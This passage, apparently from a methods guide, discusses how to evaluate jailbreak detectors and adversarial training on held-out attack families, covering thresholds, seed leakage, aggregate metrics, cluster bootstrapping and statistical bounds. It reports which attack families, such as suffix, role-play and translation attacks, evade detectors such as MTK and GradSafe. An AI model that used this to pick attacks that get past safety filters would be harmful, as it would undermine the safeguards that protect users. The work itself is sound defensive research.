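| TabICL | 0.932 → 0.636 | 0.296 | 0.947 → 0.764 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.713 → 0.705 | 0.008 | 0.783 → 0.775 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-80B, prompted | 0.676 → 0.678 | −0.002 | 0.781 → 0.725 | 0.056 |
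| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.724 → 0.672 | 0.052 | 0.755 → 0.741 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.916 → 0.713 | 0.203 | 0.976 → 0.901 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.919 → 0.722 | 0.197 | 0.967 → 0.882 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.925 → 0.688 | 0.237 | 0.977 → 0.922 | 0.055 |

TabPFN was the best detector on the application record in the ordinary folds and the worst on held-out families. The three prompted Qwen3 models learned only from 14 examples in their prompts, and their scores changed least. This suggests that the held-out test sets were not much harder in themselves, and that the other detectors had learned features specific to the attacks or servers in their training data.

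Ordinary folds can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. With both records as input, the Llama detector scored 0.984 in the ordinary folds, slightly better than with the operating-system record alone. On held-out families it scored only 0.791, far below the 0.922 in the table. The 0.922 is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best score among 30 combinations of detector and input. A fair estimate for that combination would need families that were not used to choose it.

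### Removing shared requests and templates

Jailbreak researchers often apply every attack to the same list of harmful requests. If a filter trains on 100 requests in four attack families and the test uses the same 100 requests in a fifth, the filter may recognise the requests without having learned anything about the attack. The developer can avoid this by training on 70 requests and testing on the other 30, in both the four familiar families and the fifth. The difference between the two test results then estimates the attack-shift gap. Stock phrases that appear in several families also need to be split between training and testing.

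*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on 12 attack families. One family, a group of suffix attacks called SAA, was an extreme case of repetition because all its released prompts contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new set, SAA-850, which combines 850 different requests with the released templates and suffixes. The table gives the share of prompts that one detector, MTK, caught at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

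| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA as released | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| SAA-850 | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| SAA-850 without suffixes | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

The new requests barely changed the results, so the repeated request did not cause the low detection rates. Only the rebuilt set could show this, because 500 prompts with the same request give little evidence about other requests. On the two Llama models, removing the suffixes restored detection almost completely.

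A pretrained model's training data may also include public attacks that the experiment treats as held out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Several categories of new prompts were more successful than published jailbreaks. The filters may have memorised the public prompts, but the paper notes that the new ones may instead have been different or harder. The researchers also wrote the new prompts in styles they expected to work.

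### Setting thresholds without the held-out family

Most detectors score each prompt and block those that score above a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using harmless prompts, so that the detector blocks only a small share of them, such as 5%. This requires no attacks, but the harmless prompts have to resemble real traffic.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK, a method that needs no jailbreaks for training. It compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of harmless and openly harmful reference prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported that it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 with 5% false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and detected 96.5% of jailbreaks across the 12 families, but that threshold blocked 23.6% of harmless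 prompts from real users. When they reset the threshold on real users' prompts, false alarms returned to about 5% and detection fell to 57.0%.

With thresholds from real users' prompts, the average detection rates across the 12 families were:

| Detector | False-alarm target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 1% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| MTK | 5% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
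| GradSafe | 1% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| GradSafe | 5% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 35.0% | 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 1% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 48.8% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Linear probe | 5% | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |

Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors, because they had to adapt some of them to other models. Still, none caught more than 42% of attacks on average at the 1% target. MTK's mean AUROC was nonetheless between 0.91 and 0.96, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too many harmless prompts.

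A small adjustment made with knowledge of the held-out family can greatly change the result. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. A developer who tuned the threshold on SAA could therefore report perfect detection with only 2.2 percentage points more false alarms.

Random seeds can leak information in the same way. MTK's seed determines which reference prompts it uses, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 seeds, and the released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. A seed picked at random would rank this high less than once in a million times. They draw no conclusion about how the MTK team picked the seed. But if anyone picks a seed by its results on the test families, those families are no longer held out.

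### Running and grading the attacks

An experiment can also overstate a defence's robustness by using a weak version of the held-out attack. Suffixes found for one model may fail on another, so the experimenter should normally repeat the search against the finished defence. Tehabsim and colleagues found low detection rates even with published prompts that they did not optimise further. Zhang and colleagues adapted an attack to MTK, and MTK's detection rate against it was 85%.

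Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two attacks that could respond to its refusals. The attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. But they were not designed to vary their queries to avoid forming clusters, so the experiment did not test an attacker who knows how AdvGuard works.

Grading can favour some attack families over others, and results also depend on what counts as an attack. King and colleagues treated a session as harmless if an attacker had tampered with a tool but the agent never used it. When they counted these sessions as attacks, along with others in which the tampering had no confirmed effect, the trained detectors' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. Both definitions are reasonable, but they create different detection tasks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*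 (2026) tested five attack families on seven language models, and the ranking of the models also depended on how it measured success.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that a standard grader had marked as harmful and found that only three contained actionable help. They therefore report how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how much harm the detectors prevented.

### Training the language model itself

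Some defences change the language model instead of adding a detector. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) trains a model to resist customers who fine-tune it on harmful examples, then tests it on four other kinds of attack: hidden trigger phrases, GCG suffixes, PAIR and TAP. It reports that the model remained robust and concludes that the training method improves resistance more broadly. But PAIR and TAP are closely related, so the test covers perhaps three independent families.

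A test on held-out attacks should also include the model as it was before adversarial training, because it may already have resisted some of them. Fu and colleagues made this comparison when they used PAIR and DeepInception to attack models they had trained against suffix attacks, and the improvement differed widely between the two.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a small, fixed set of harmful prompts leaves models vulnerable to simple changes, such as putting the request in the past tense or translating it. It proposes training on prompts from a generative model instead. This could cover more attacks, but it makes it harder to check which attack families are held out. If the generated data include past-tense requests, past-tense rephrasing is no longer a held-out family, even if nobody added those requests on purpose.

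### What leave-one-family-out estimates

A leave-one-family-out experiment with k families trains k models. Its average score is

(1/k) · Σᵢ ASRᵢ(f₋ᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without family i, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate (ASR) of family i against that model. The average describes a training procedure that uses k − 1 families. It does not describe the model that the developer will deploy, which usually trains on all k and so has no held-out family left to test it.

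Tehabsim and colleagues found that training a detector on an extra attack family can make it worse against other attacks. They replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. On Llama 3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA also fell, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

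Changing a language model's safety data can also change its weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models were to each of 3,212 harmful prompts. On prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, vulnerabilities had a correlation of 0.77 between two training runs with the same data, but about 0.31 when only the safety data differed. The correlation stayed high on human-written jailbreaks. Removing one attack family is normally a smaller change than replacing the whole safety dataset, but models from different folds may still have different weaknesses.

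The folds in a leave-one-family-out experiment are not independent. With seven attack families, any two models share five of their six training families, and each trains on the family used to test the other. Dividing the standard deviation of the seven scores by √7 therefore doesn't give a reliable standard error for their average.

One solution is to reserve some families for a final test. With 12 families, a developer could use leave-one-family-out on nine to choose a training method, train the final model on all nine, and test that model once on the other three. The counting bounds would then apply to the final model, although three families are too few to give a tight bound for new families.

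### Mean, worst family and union

Experimenters usually combine the results for several families into one number. The mean is the average attack success rate across families, and the worst-family score is the highest. The union score is the share of requests for which at least one family succeeds. The table shows an invented example in which three defences face the same ten requests under three attack families, and it lists the requests on which each attack succeeds.

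| Defence | Suffixes | Role-play | Translation | Mean ASR | Worst family | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| C | None | None | 1 to 6 | 20% | 60% | 60% |

The mean suits an attacker who picks a family at random. An attacker who must use one family for every request can reach the worst-family score, while one who can try all three on each request can reach the union, which is the share of requests on which at least one family succeeds. Readers cannot compute the union from the three separate rates, so experimenters need to publish results for each request.

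Detectors with almost the same mean score can differ widely in their worst score. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of detectors on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Over five attacks on the LLaVA model, GradSafe and JailGuard had mean AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.729, but their worst scores were 0.056 and 0.616. An AUROC of 0.056 means that GradSafe rated that attack as less suspicious than harmless inputs about 94% of the time.

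Some researchers use "union" for an average. For example, the "union mean" in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) is the average accuracy over all ten attacks. One network in the paper has a union mean of 42.79% but an accuracy of 1.69% under one of the attacks, so its accuracy is at most 1.69% against an attacker who can choose among all ten.

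Chance also tends to inflate the worst-family score. If seven families all have a true attack success rate of 10% and each is tested on 50 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 16%. In a leave-one-family-out experiment, each family is tested on a different model, so the union of successful attacks does not give the failure rate of any single model.

### Resampling by cluster

Resampling by cluster, also called a cluster bootstrap, gives a confidence interval that allows for outcomes sharing a request, a template or a server. It has four steps:

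1. Group the outcomes by whatever they share, such as the original request.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
3. Compute the score using every outcome in each drawn group, counting a group twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The test set in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) has 42,899 examples, but they come from only 1,400 original prompts, each of which the researchers sent to four models with four attack techniques and two randomness settings. At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points if all the examples were independent and 2.6 points if the examples from each prompt always agreed. The margin needs to be calculated by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for how much the examples actually agree.

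The right way to cluster the data depends on what the experimenter wants to generalise to. King and colleagues grouped attacks by the specific tampering and harmless sessions by server. XGBoost's held-out score on the operating-system record was 0.750, with a standard error of 0.081. This standard error is the average uncertainty in one family's score, so it does not measure how much the result might differ for an eighth family.

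Resampling whole attack families works badly when there are few of them. AdvGuard's four held-out recall rates would give a 95% interval from about 99.93% to 100%. The interval is narrow because resampling can only repeat results already in the data, so it can't account for a fifth family that evades the detector completely.

### Comparing a result with a bound

An experiment can be compared directly with a bound only if both measure the same loss. A bound on a judge's error rate, for example, can't be compared directly with an AUROC or a detection rate. Suppose a judge catches 57% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of other prompts. Its error rate is 24% if half of all prompts are attacks, but only 8.8% if a tenth are.

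The experiment must also measure error on the same population of attacks that the bound covers. If a bound limits the error on a mix of six attack families to 20%, the error on a seventh family can't confirm or refute it, whether that error is 5% or 45%. The model must be the same as well. A leave-one-family-out average can't test a bound on the final model, because it averages the errors of other models, each trained without one of the families.

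The comparison must also allow for sampling error. Suppose a bound puts the ASR at no more than 10%, with 97.5% confidence, and an attack succeeds on 45 of 300 new requests from the same population. The measured rate is 15%, and its exact 97.5% lower limit is about 11%. This is above the bound, a contradiction that would happen by chance at most 5% of the time if all the assumptions held. With 36 successes, the measured rate would be 12%, but the lower limit would be below 10%, so there would be no contradiction.

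The developer has to choose the bound before seeing the test results. Someone who computes 20 versions and reports the one closest to the measured rate will make the bound look tighter than it is. Dai and colleagues' loss predictions for image classifiers have a related weakness, because the researchers fitted the slopes using measurements under the new threat models.

A developer can use new attacks to fairly test an upper limit on the share of families that would defeat a model. If the model withstands all 12 families it is tested on, the 95% upper limit is 22%. The developer can record that limit, keep the model unchanged, and test it on the next ten families that researchers publish. If the true share were 22% and the families were independent draws, six or more of the ten would defeat the model only about 1% of the time. Six defeats would be strong evidence that the new families did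 not come from the same distribution as the old ones, or that the original tests were too weak.
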